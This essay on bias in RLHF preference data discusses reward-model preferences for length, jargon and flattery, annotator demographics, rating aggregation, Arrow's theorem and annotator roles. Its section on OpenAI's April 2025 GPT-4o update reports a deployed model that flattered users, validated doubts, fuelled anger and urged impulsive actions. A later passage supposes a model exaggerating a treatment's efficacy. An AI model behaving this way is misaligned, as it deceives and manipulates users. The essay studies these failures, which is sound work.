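The derivations so far assume that the reward model learns annotators' preferences accurately. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this assumption for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o write pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair. The researchers compared the majority verdicts with the scores of four reward models, all trained on the same public preference dataset, and with the choices of three commercial language models acting as judges.

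The models preferred the answer with the exaggerated feature more than 60 percent of the time, and they contradicted the human majority in 39.4 percent of cases. Part of that conflict is surely human noise, since each majority came from only three people. The correlations are clearer evidence of a difference, because having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and at −0.12 with people's. People therefore slightly disliked the features that the models tended to score higher.

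The reward models' bias toward lists comes mostly from people. In the models' training data, when only one of two answers had a list, annotators chose it 65.5 percent of the time. The models scored the answer with a list higher in 89.5 percent of test pairs. Even a slight learned preference can produce a gap like this, because the model will score the list higher in every pair that is otherwise equal, while people will still split. The models disagreed with the human majority on this feature in only about 15 percent of pairs.

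Annotators chose the answer with more jargon 54.4 percent of the time in the training data, but the reward models' preferences differed from the human judges' on more than half of the jargon test pairs. This is probably because jargon often appears in answers that are better for other reasons, such as expertise, so the reward models learn to score jargon itself highly, even when the expertise is missing. The rate of disagreement was similar for vagueness. The preference for length was milder, at 60.1 percent.

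People chose the flattering answer about half the time, and the reward models were close to that, but the language models acting as judges chose it about 75 to 85 percent of the time. A developer who replaced annotators with AI judges to avoid people's preference for flattery could therefore make the problem worse. Although the reward models came close to people's overall rate, they disagreed with people about which flattering answers were better in about 40 percent of pairs.

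Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on artificial pairs in which the worse answer also had the unwanted feature. Disagreement with human judges fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose by a few points for lists and flattery, which the models had already favoured no more often than people did overall. This supports the distinction between biases that arose in the reward model and those that reflect people's taste. Extra training can undo the first kind, but it moves the model away from people's judgements on the second.

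All the questions were single-turn and in English, and the judges on most features lived in the US or UK. The labels in the training collection came from people other than the judges, so some of the gap may be a difference between the two groups.

### Who rates, and how the developer combines the ratings

The evidence so far is indirect. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests directly whether changing the annotators changes the finished model. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany, each of whom rated five answers to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Some of the answers were offensive because a small model without safety filtering had written them.

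Groups rated the same material differently. Men's toxicity ratings were 18 percent lower than women's. Conservative participants rated answers 27 percent higher for emotional awareness than liberal participants did, and Black participants rated them 44 percent higher than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on five-point ratings, so they probably describe differences in odds rather than in points on the scale.

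The researchers then fine-tuned seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness scores by 0.049, and training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised them by 0.046. These differences, which the paper describes as about 3 to 5 percentage points, are small but statistically significant, and each appeared only in the quality that the annotators had rated.

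Higher scores here don't mean better models, because GPT-4o-mini's standard for emotional awareness may be closer to that of the liberal and White participants. Its scores agreed with those of human experts 85 percent of the time, but the experts may share the same leaning. The results show only that annotators' backgrounds measurably affect the model.

The way the researchers combined the ratings left a larger one. Using toxicity ratings from everybody, they compared several ways of handling disagreement:

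| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
| --- | --- |
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rating per answer | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | −0.039 |

The gap between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote is 0.084, more than twice the effect of switching between women's and men's ratings. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries information that a majority vote discards. Keeping every rating also leaves more data to train on, but that can't fully explain the gap, because averaging gives one label per answer, as a majority vote is meant to, and still worked much better. Having less data may explain why requiring unanimity did so badly, since participants disagreed about some 85 percent of answers and only about 260 of the 1,761 remained.

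Other technical choices mattered too. Reducing the five-point scale to a yes or no shrank the effect from −0.242 to −0.198. When the researchers trained for both qualities at once, direct preference optimization reduced toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, reduced it by 0.020 with the same amount of data. Engineers usually don't think of these decisions as choices about whose values count.

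### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and withdrew it because it made the model flatter users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The rollout finished on April 25. The problem was clear by April 27, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version the next day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

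OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

This could take little reweighting, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.2 below a frank one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score it 0.3 above. If the primary signal has a weight of 80 percent and user ratings 20 percent, the flattering answer scores 0.10 below the frank one overall. With equal weights, it scores 0.05 above. If β is 0.1 and the starting model flatters half the time, the trained model flatters in 27 percent of answers with the first weighting and 62 percent with the second, even though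 the ratings are the same in both cases.

A thumbs rating, unlike a contractor's, comes from the person who wrote the prompt. That person often holds the belief that the answer endorses and may enjoy hearing that they are right. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that letting people judge answers to their own prompts produces more sycophantic models than using independent annotators. They haven't tested this, and the GPT-4o case is only loosely consistent with it, because OpenAI changed several things together, including how the model used memory and newer data, and published no experiment that separates their effects.

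The account is more informative about why OpenAI didn't catch the problem. Its release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and its other evaluations looked good. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so if users' approval leans towards flattery, a more flattering model will do better on them. A few expert testers did say that the model felt slightly off, but the company decided to launch because users liked it.

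## Why some bias cannot be removed

OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o because it judged flattery to be a fault, which its users' ratings could not have told it.

Developers can remove some biases from preference data with better forms, better statistics or more attentive annotators, but four separate arguments suggest that others will remain. First, it is impossible to tell from choices alone which part of them is a mistake. Second, calling an answer harmful requires a view about which errors are worse. Third, no method of combining rankings meets every reasonable condition. Fourth, correcting a bias requires a correct label for comparison, and somebody has to supply that label.

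### Value and bias fit the same choices

In the simplest version of the first argument, the score gap that a reward model learns is a sum:

observed gap = value + bias

When 55 percent of annotators choose the longer of two answers, the observed gap is about 0.20. The annotators may value the extra detail at 0.20 and have no bias. They may place no value on the detail and mistake length for effort, in which case the whole gap is bias. Or the longer answer could serve them worse, with a value of −0.30, and a bias of 0.50 in its favor could hide this. Collecting more votes would measure the gap more precisely but would not show how much of it is bias.

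*Whose?*, a chapter of a Stanford online textbook on learning from human preferences, calls a version of this the inversion problem. In its example, an AI learns to help academics review papers. One reviewer writes 800 words per review and another writes 400, so a developer might conclude that the first is more thorough and have the AI learn mostly from her. But the two may be equally expert and have different amounts of time. The first could be a professor with a light teaching load, and the second a postdoc who writes his reviews at midnight.

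*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a person's behaviour alone is not enough to separate their preferences from their biases. It models the person as a reward function R, which gives a number to every action in every situation, and a planner p, which turns those numbers into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, π, which fits every pair for which p(R) = π.

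The observer in their proof knows π perfectly and can predict what the person would do in every situation. Even so, every possible reward function fits, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and produces π anyway. Three readings of an annotator who always picks the longer answer show how far apart the candidates can be:

| Reading | Reward for picking the long answer | Reward for picking the short answer | How she chooses |
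| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes the long answer whatever the rewards |

All three readings predict the same choice every time. But a machine meant to serve her would write long answers under the first reading, short ones under the second, and have no reason to prefer either under the third. Using an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever the machine does, its loss would be at least half of the worst possible under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

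When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward. A programmer could produce each of the three readings by adding a few instructions to a description of the behaviour, so all three are close in length to the shortest program that fits. A sensible reading of a real person probably needs a longer program, because it must specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and the program would have to include the size of that difference.

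This last step is a conjecture and the weakest part of the argument. A full account of someone's values and biases might be the shortest program for their behaviour, much as the laws of physics may be the shortest description of what physicists observe. But even then, simplicity couldn't separate that account from one in which the person wants the opposite of everything and acts against those wants, because the two programs differ by little more than a pair of minus signs.

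A more practical objection is that nobody thinks annotators are anti-rational. People judge each other's values and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. These can't be learned from behaviour alone, so a developer has to add some.

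The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that annotators are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose what they value more and that their errors are random. Under this assumption, systematic mistakes are indistinguishable from values.

A richer noise model could do better by giving each annotator their own habits, such as a lean towards long answers, and estimating these along with the scores. Armstrong and Mindermann describe one such attempt as promising. It starts from noisy rationality and then adapts to fit a person who errs systematically. A developer could also measure how much an answer's length misleads annotators on questions with known answers, such as the date of a treaty, and subtract the same amount on other questions.

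That would be a reasonable correction, but it assumes that length misleads people about advice as much as about dates, when good advice may take longer to give. So richer noise models suffice only if they come with an assumption about values or about mistakes. The assumption can be mild and easy to defend, but no one can tell from the choices alone whether it is true.

### How much evidence makes an answer harmful

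A developer who knew exactly what annotators valued would still face a second difficulty, the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Philosophers of science call this inductive risk.

*The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) gives the classic argument that scientists make value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we need to be much more certain that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

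An annotator who labels an answer "harmful" also has to decide how much evidence is enough. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful. Annotators following a strict guideline catch 95 of these but also flag 270 of the 900 safe answers. Annotators following a lenient one catch 70 and wrongly flag 45. The strict guideline catches 25 more harmful answers but adds 225 false alarms, so it is better only if missing a harmful answer is more than nine times as bad as flagging a safe one. Whether it is that bad cannot be determined from the 1,000 answers. The risk threshold described earlier applies the same trade-off to a single answer.

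More accurate annotators would make fewer errors of both kinds, but accuracy costs money and has limits. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) makes this point about animal cancer studies, where a two-year test on 200 rats cost roughly $3 million. With a given test, scientists can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

Douglas's main example closely resembles annotation. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had received dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists have classified the slides of the female rats' livers at least three times: for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and for the paper industry in 1990. The slides were the same, but the number of rats classified as having tumours changed.

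By 1990 the field had adopted new categories that were supposed to make such classifications clearer. The seven pathologists who used them still couldn't agree, so they voted, and their report described four votes out of seven as a consensus. The new counts led Maine to relax its regulation of dioxin.

A pathologist in a dioxin study who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers and make dioxin look safer than it is, while calling them all malignant will raise false alarms and lead to needless regulation. Even experts with a written standard and no time pressure had to choose which error to risk on such slides, and annotators have to make the same choice with borderline answers.

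Hiding the source of each slide helps less than one might expect. If pathologists don't know which rats received dioxin, and borderline growths are equally common in every group, bias in either direction affects all groups alike and mostly cancels out of the comparison. But in this study most of the borderline growths came from the rats on higher doses, whose livers also showed visible signs of poisoning. Hiding which model wrote an answer likewise helps prevent favouritism, but it doesn't help an annotator decide how to judge a borderline answer.

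The main objection to Rudner came from Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. He argued that scientists should only state how probable each hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting any, and leave decisions to others. Suppose a test shows that a batch of polio vaccine is very probably free of live virus. That might be good enough for pet monkeys but not for children. The hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active virus" doesn't specify who will receive the vaccine, so there is no single measure of how bad a mistake would be.

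The objection applies well to preference data, because an annotator who labels an answer about drug doses rarely knows whether the label will train a homework helper for children or a tool for pharmacists. It would often be better to ask the annotator how likely the answer is to cause harm, and let someone who knows how the model will be used decide how much risk to accept.

Rudner had anticipated this reply, and answered that stating a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. This isn't very convincing, because someone can be 98 percent confident that a vaccine is safe without first accepting a claim about their own confidence. But Jeffrey did not present his view as fully satisfactory, and later philosophers have found better answers than Rudner's. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right about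 Rudner's original argument but defends his conclusion, partly by re-examining the form in which scientists must report their results. Annotators also have to report their beliefs in a set form, and someone who puts the chance of harm at 2 percent may have only the words "safe" and "unsafe" to choose from.

Douglas points out that people must make many judgments before anyone can calculate a probability, such as when a pathologist decides how to classify a growth. Whoever later sets policy sees the tumour count but not the borderline slides behind it. An annotator asked for a probability of harm must similarly decide whether a mild stomach ache counts as harm, or whether an ambiguous request was a joke. Jeffrey's proposal would therefore take much, but not all, of the weighing out of the labels, and somebody else would have to do the part it removed.

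### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Suppose annotators had no biases and never made a mistake. A developer who wants one model for everybody would still have to combine their preferences. Three annotators might rank three pieces of advice for the employee whose colleague takes credit for her work:

| Annotator | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Confront him | Private word | Formal complaint |
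| 2 | Private word | Formal complaint | Confront him |
| 3 | Formal complaint | Confront him | Private word |

Two of the three annotators prefer confrontation to a private word, two prefer a private word to a complaint, and two prefer a complaint to confrontation. These majority preferences form a cycle, which a reward model cannot represent because it gives each answer a single score. Fitted to these votes, the Bradley-Terry formula gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on each pair, although every vote was two to one.

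The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this difficulty is general. In its standard form, his theorem concerns a finite group of at least two people who each rank at least three options, with ties allowed. It shows that no rule can turn every possible combination of their rankings into a single group ranking without cycles and also satisfy these conditions:

- **Unanimity.** If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
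- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The group's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B, and not on where they place C.
- **No dictator.** There is no one person whose every strict preference the group ranking follows, whatever the others think.

A reward model always produces a ranking without cycles, so it has to violate one of these conditions. When it is equivalent to a Borda count, it violates independence. This is why an answer that nobody preferred could change the winner in the earlier example.

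The theorem applies only when there are three or more answers to choose from, because a majority vote between two meets all the conditions. It shows that no rule can meet them for every possible set of preferences, but a particular dataset may contain no conflict. If annotators' views line up on a single scale from cautious to permissive, and each prefers answers closer to their own position, majority votes never form a circle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Many disagreements about safety may be roughly like this.

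More importantly, the theorem is about rankings, and many developers collect ratings. Averaging ratings from 0 to 100 satisfies natural versions of all three conditions, but the average makes sense only if one person's 60 means the same as another's.

Suppose two annotators each rate a full answer 60 and a cautious answer 50, while a third rates them 10 and 90. The cautious answer wins on average, by 63 to 43. If the developer first stretches each person's ratings so that their lowest becomes 0 and their highest 100, the full answer wins by 67 to 33. The third annotator may care eight times as much as the others, or may just use more of the scale. The developer can't tell which from the ratings, and so has to decide whether to trust the size of the gaps. Stretching the scales also brings back the original problem, because adding a third answer can change a person's highest or lowest rating,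 and so change which of the first two answers wins.

Stanford lists Arrow's theorem among the results showing that no single solution is fair by every criterion. That is a reasonable use of the theorem, but it doesn't imply that all methods are equally bad. A developer can reasonably prefer one method to another, or avoid pooling preferences across groups by training a separate model for each. But the data doesn't determine which choice to make, and different choices favour different people.

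### A correction needs a reference label

Because bias is always relative to a standard, a developer who wants to correct a label needs a right one to compare it with.

Google's safety experts judged the DICES conversations more strictly than ordinary annotators did. A developer could conclude from the same data either that the annotators are too lenient or that the experts are too strict, depending on which group the developer takes as the reference. A third group could judge between them, but someone would then have to check that group's judgments too. The checking can end only with a fact that anyone can verify or with somebody's judgment.

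Correcting annotators to what they would choose if they reasoned well requires a standard of good reasoning, and people disagree about that too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a 1974 experiment on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people break a standard rule of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A developer who wants to correct annotators' dislike of risk must therefore first decide that disliking risk is an error.

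The argument has little force for the many judgments that can be checked against facts, such as whether code runs or when a treaty was signed. This raises the question of how far a developer could get by relying on facts and outcomes instead of preferences.

### Aspirations instead of preferences

Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that developers should stop aligning AI to pooled preferences, because human preferences are often harmful and representing more people's preferences only reproduces more of the harm. They note that roughly 30 percent of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. A model that represented everyone faithfully would have to endorse this view wherever it is common. To prevent that, its developers would have to overrule the people who hold it.

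They also argue that people say they want accuracy and honesty but, in the moment, reward answers that agree with them. Hiring annotators doesn't solve this, because annotators judge answers on unfamiliar subjects by their fluency, confidence and length.

Kazeev and Phan propose a minimum standard that no group's preferences may override. Under this standard, a model should aim at competence, meaning it solves the user's actual problem, while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. Developers would measure each of these against something other than approval. They could judge a business plan by whether the business survives, accuracy by how well the model's forecasts turn out, and honesty by whether its stated confidence matches the probabilities it has computed.

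This proposal is the best argument against accepting bias as inevitable, and much of it is right. Flattery can sway an annotator's rating more easily than it can improve an outcome. If OpenAI had judged the GPT-4o update by whether users made better decisions, it would probably have noticed the problem sooner. The proposal also shows that developers who find a bias in the data don't have to respect it merely because people really hold it.

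But the paper acknowledges that the floor leaves many of the disputed judgments open. Above the floor, it describes a wide range of legitimate disagreements in which no external test favours either side. One of its examples is direct versus indirect communication, the issue that divides annotators over confronting the colleague. For such questions, the paper recommends presenting the range of reasonable views or adapting to the user.

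Someone also has to choose which outcomes to count. Kazeev and Phan observe that educational advice could be scored by the student's later earnings, her independence, or its effect on civic life. They would choose among these according to the user's goal, and treat a dispute about goals as another legitimate disagreement. But the difficulty remains in the painkiller example, where the user's goal is clear. Giving the dose and referring her to a pharmacist can both be accurate, honest and lawful. Counting outcomes would show how many people found relief and how many had a bleed, but not how many cases of relief make up for one bleed.

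Outcomes can't be the only test either. A model that evaluated its answers only by their results might learn to exaggerate how well a treatment works, because confident patients are more likely to take their medicine. Kazeev and Phan therefore make honesty a limit that good results can't override, though they accept that the limit can't be absolute in practice. Their model would help write a persuasive sales pitch but would not invent a testimonial. Many people would draw the line there, but where to draw it is still a judgment someone has to make.

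Critics might object that the floor is itself a set of cultural values from the Western Enlightenment. Kazeev and Phan reply that a standard should be judged by how it works, not where it came from. Accuracy can be tested against reality, whereas a norm about gender roles can be tested only against what people think. They concede that the choice to rely on external tests is itself made from within a tradition.

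Kazeev and Phan's reply is strong for accuracy but weaker for lawfulness. In parts of the Middle East, people commonly get jobs through *wasta*, or personal connections. Researchers can measure how predictably an employer applies its rules, but no measurement shows that predictable rules should outweigh an obligation to a cousin. Kazeev and Phan offer several reasons from the history of corrupt states, and these may be excellent, but they are reasons for holding a value. Their proposal reduces the number of questions that depend on preferences and openly states a standard for some of the rest.

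### Which biases a developer can remove

The Stanford chapter claims that every technical choice in preference learning is a value choice about whose preferences matter. It argues that developers can't avoid these choices and can only make them openly or hide them behind claims of "technical neutrality". Rudner similarly argued in 1953 that scientists who ignore their value judgments still make them, only haphazardly.

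The claim about openness follows from the four arguments wherever a value is really at stake. But "every technical choice" is too strong, since some corrections take nobody's side. Biases differ in how much a developer can do about them:

| Bias | What a developer can do | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order of the two answers | Randomise it | A little extra noise |
| Inattention | Estimate it from questions with obvious answers, and correct for it | Error in the estimate |
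| Length | Compare answers of similar length, or adjust the scores | Uncertainty about how much length is worth |
| Risk threshold | Replace one threshold with another | A threshold |
| Offensiveness | Correct misunderstandings, then choose whose reaction counts | A lean towards the people chosen |

**Answer order.** Suppose answer A wins 65 percent of votes when it appears first and 45 percent when it appears second. The score gaps are 0.62 and −0.20. If appearing first adds a fixed amount b to an answer's score, the gaps are v + b and v − b, where v is the value of A over B. Solving gives v = 0.21 and b = 0.41. This separates value from bias, which according to the first argument requires an assumption. The assumption here, which nobody disputes, is that an answer's position has no bearing on its quality.

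A developer who randomises the order doesn't need the calculation. A wins 55 percent of the votes pooled across both orders, which implies a gap of 0.20, almost exactly the right value. If a new model's answer were always shown first, the new model would win 60 percent of the time against an equally good model.

Randomising works less well for the wording of a question. If half the annotators read that a drug is safe for 98 percent of people and half read that it harms 2 percent, averaging their answers gives a compromise between the two framings, which may not match what people would think on reflection. When changing the wording changes the question, as when annotators are asked to judge facts rather than rule violations, the developer has to choose which question to ask.

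A noise model can correct most of the error caused by inattention. In the earlier example, a fifth of annotators flipped coins, which reduced the vote for A from 80 percent to 74. A developer who knows the share of coin-flippers can reverse this: (0.74 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.80. If the developer wrongly believes that only a tenth flip coins, the same calculation gives 77 percent, which is still closer to the true 80 percent than 74 is.

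According to Ghafouri and colleagues, such corrections are enough only when annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views about it, and use a form that doesn't distort those views. Disagreement is then mostly random error, and pooling their judgments recovers the real preference. They think many comparisons between clearly better and clearly worse answers meet these conditions.

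**Length.** A developer can easily remove the whole effect of length from the scores, but may not want to. If 0.15 of the 0.20 gap is a mistake and 0.05 reflects a real liking for detail, removing the whole gap replaces a bias of 0.15 toward long answers with a smaller bias of 0.05 against them. To get closer to zero, the developer would need to find out when readers use the extra detail, for example by testing what they understood or did afterwards. Research can therefore keep reducing length bias, even if no one can say exactly when it has gone.

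**Risk threshold.** A developer can tell annotators the real chance of harm and remind them that refusals have downsides. After that, the developer can only exchange one threshold for another, because every model accepts some level of risk. The threshold is 100 percent for a model that always answers, zero for one that always refuses, and somewhere in between for every other model. Averaging annotators' thresholds just produces another one. If one annotator accepts a 1.0 percent risk and another accepts 4.8 percent, the average is 2.9 percent, which is neither annotator's threshold.

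**Offensiveness.** Some of this bias can be reduced, because annotators who misread a dialect are making a factual mistake that better-informed annotators can correct. But there is no sign that Black or White annotators misunderstood the words in the chatbot's conversation about "the lynching tree", which 70 percent of Black annotators and 36 percent of White annotators called unsafe. With equal numbers of each group, 53 percent of annotators would vote "unsafe", but with four White annotators for every Black one, 43 percent would, and the majority label would change to "safe".

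## What annotators are for, and which biases are therefore faults

Whether that change from "unsafe" to "safe" is a mistake depends on why the developer asked annotators. If the annotators were standing in for the company's safety team, the label should match what the team would have said. If they were a sample of the public, the label should match what the public thinks, and the ratio of Black to White annotators should match the population's. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles annotators can have.

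### Extension, evidence and authority

In the extension role, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to review. They should answer as the designers would, so designers who disagree with a label can change it.

In the evidence role, annotators know something the designers don't. It may be a fact, such as whether a dose is correct, or a community's view, such as whether its members would find a phrase rude. Designers who disagree with these labels have a reason to change their own minds.

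In the authority role, annotators decide. Designers have reason to act on their verdict because the annotators represent the wider population, not because they are likely to be right. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature.

Each role calls for a different way of collecting the data:

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the work | How to pool disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
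| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Which answer best fits company policy? | Designers' own labels, or agreement between annotators | Usually one label |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement between annotators | Usually one label |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Not by agreement or designers' labels | Keep the percentages |
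| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Not by agreement or designers' labels | Majority rule is a starting point, but fairness may require something else |

A single label makes sense for facts, such as the treaty date, because a majority vote is reliable when annotators are usually right and err independently (Condorcet's jury theorem). Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that real voters almost never fully meet these conditions, although versions of the theorem with weaker conditions exist. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer, so it can't support majority rule where that is in doubt.

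### When annotators find a joke offensive

Suppose a user wants a joke for a speech at his uncle's retirement party, and the model writes one about the uncle's age. Of 100 annotators from one country, 70 call the joke offensive. The designers live elsewhere and think it is harmless.

If the annotators' role is extension, the 70 labels are errors, so the designers correct them and add an example to the guide. If the same people keep flagging jokes about age, the designers stop hiring them.

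If the annotators are there to show what people in their country think, their labels are data. Assuming a random sample, about 70 percent of people there would take offence at the joke, give or take 9 percentage points. The designers found it funny, but that doesn't affect the estimate. The data can still contain errors, for instance if most annotators were students or some misread a pun. The designers can also misuse the data by applying it to everybody. If the country has 5 percent of the model's users, and 10 percent of users elsewhere would object, then only 13 percent of all users would.

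If the annotators hold authority, the result is a decision. Suppose the company chose the 100 annotators by lot from the people the model serves in that country, and agreed beforehand to accept their vote. The model would then stop telling such jokes there, even if every designer thought the panel had misjudged them. The designers could complain that the draw was unfair or the question misleading, but not simply that they would have voted differently.

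The same 100 votes would therefore enter the training data as "not offensive", as 70 percent, or as "offensive".

### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for in 2022

Two papers from 2022 show how differently developers have understood the annotators' job. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT with about 40 contractors. The researchers acknowledge that the contractors and OpenAI's customers influenced the result, but they say plainly that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. When choosing contractors, they compared candidates' labels with their own and applied a soft cut-off at 75 percent agreement.

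The designers also changed the standard between stages, telling contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. This makes sense if annotators are there to apply the designers' judgment, but not if they are there as a sample of the public, whose values wouldn't change with the stage of a project.

The screening test doesn't seem to have made contractors more consistent with one another. Those who passed it agreed 72.6 percent of the time, compared with 77.3 percent in a separate group that never took it. The written instructions may have mattered more than the test, unless the second group had easier material.

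Anthropic did almost the opposite. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They chose workers whose conversations with the model were sophisticated and varied, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth as much as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Coyne classifies this approach as the evidence role.

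When Anthropic's researchers later labelled about 320 examples, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63 percent of the time. OpenAI's cut-off would have counted against a candidate with that score, though the two companies' tasks differed. The largest reward model trained on the crowdworkers' choices agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. This would be expected if some of the disagreement came from individual errors that pooling the choices removed.

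Some of the crowdworkers' choices were faults by almost any standard. Bai and colleagues told them that lying isn't helpful, but the workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work.

Developers' later documents can be less informative about the annotators' role. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes Anthropic's statement for Claude 3, which lists what data workers do, such as selecting preferred outputs, but not whose standard they should apply. The statement for Claude 4 is similar. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviewed 281 academic papers and found that many also didn't specify whose values or norms they were aligning a model to, or which ones.

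### What agreement scores measure

Low agreement between annotators is as easy to misread as high agreement, because what it means depends on the annotators' role.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, showed this with an experiment on hate speech. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts under different instructions:

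| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa is a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two annotators. In the first group, chance alone would produce about 67 percent agreement. The observed agreement was 74 percent, about a fifth of the way from 67 to 100, which gives a kappa of 0.20.

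Since the posts were the same and the groups were assigned at random, the difference comes from the instructions. A kappa of 0.78 shows that people could follow the guidelines, but not that the guidelines define hate speech well. A kappa of 0.20 would be a bad result for a company enforcing its content policy, but a researcher surveying people's views could learn a lot from the same labels. The short definition barely helped, and annotators who had it disagreed about much the same posts as those giving their personal views, so they probably fell back on their own opinions.

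Röttger and colleagues distinguish descriptive annotation, which surveys people's beliefs, from prescriptive annotation, which asks annotators to apply one written belief. This corresponds roughly to Coyne's distinction between evidence about views and extension. Röttger and colleagues argue that dataset creators should choose one approach, because a dataset that follows neither gives a poor picture of people's beliefs and doesn't apply any one belief consistently.

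An agreement score is hard to interpret unless the annotators' role is stated, as Anthropic's dataset shows. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that new annotators matched the dataset's original labels 59 percent of the time, where guessing would give about 50. This would be alarming if the original crowdworkers had been applying Anthropic's judgment. But they were using their own ideas of "helpful" and "harmless", so the mismatch could reflect either carelessness or honest differences, and the percentage doesn't show which.

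A closer look at disagreement can sometimes help distinguish differences in taste from random error. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), agreement between annotators was barely above chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07. But one annotator favoured reasoning models in 70 to 80 percent of comparisons on most qualities, while another preferred the non-reasoning versions. Annotators also seemed to give different weight to qualities such as engagement when choosing an overall winner. These patterns suggest differences in taste more than random error. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of agreement measures, recommends that researchers also report how labels are distributed and whether particular groups disagree systematically.

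### Three ways to confuse the roles

Evidence and authority can be combined, as they are in a jury. People have reason to accept its verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are randomly chosen. Extension and authority can't be combined, according to Coyne, because a panel that the designers select for agreement and overrule at will is not independent. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, unless the designers want to follow the facts or the community's views.

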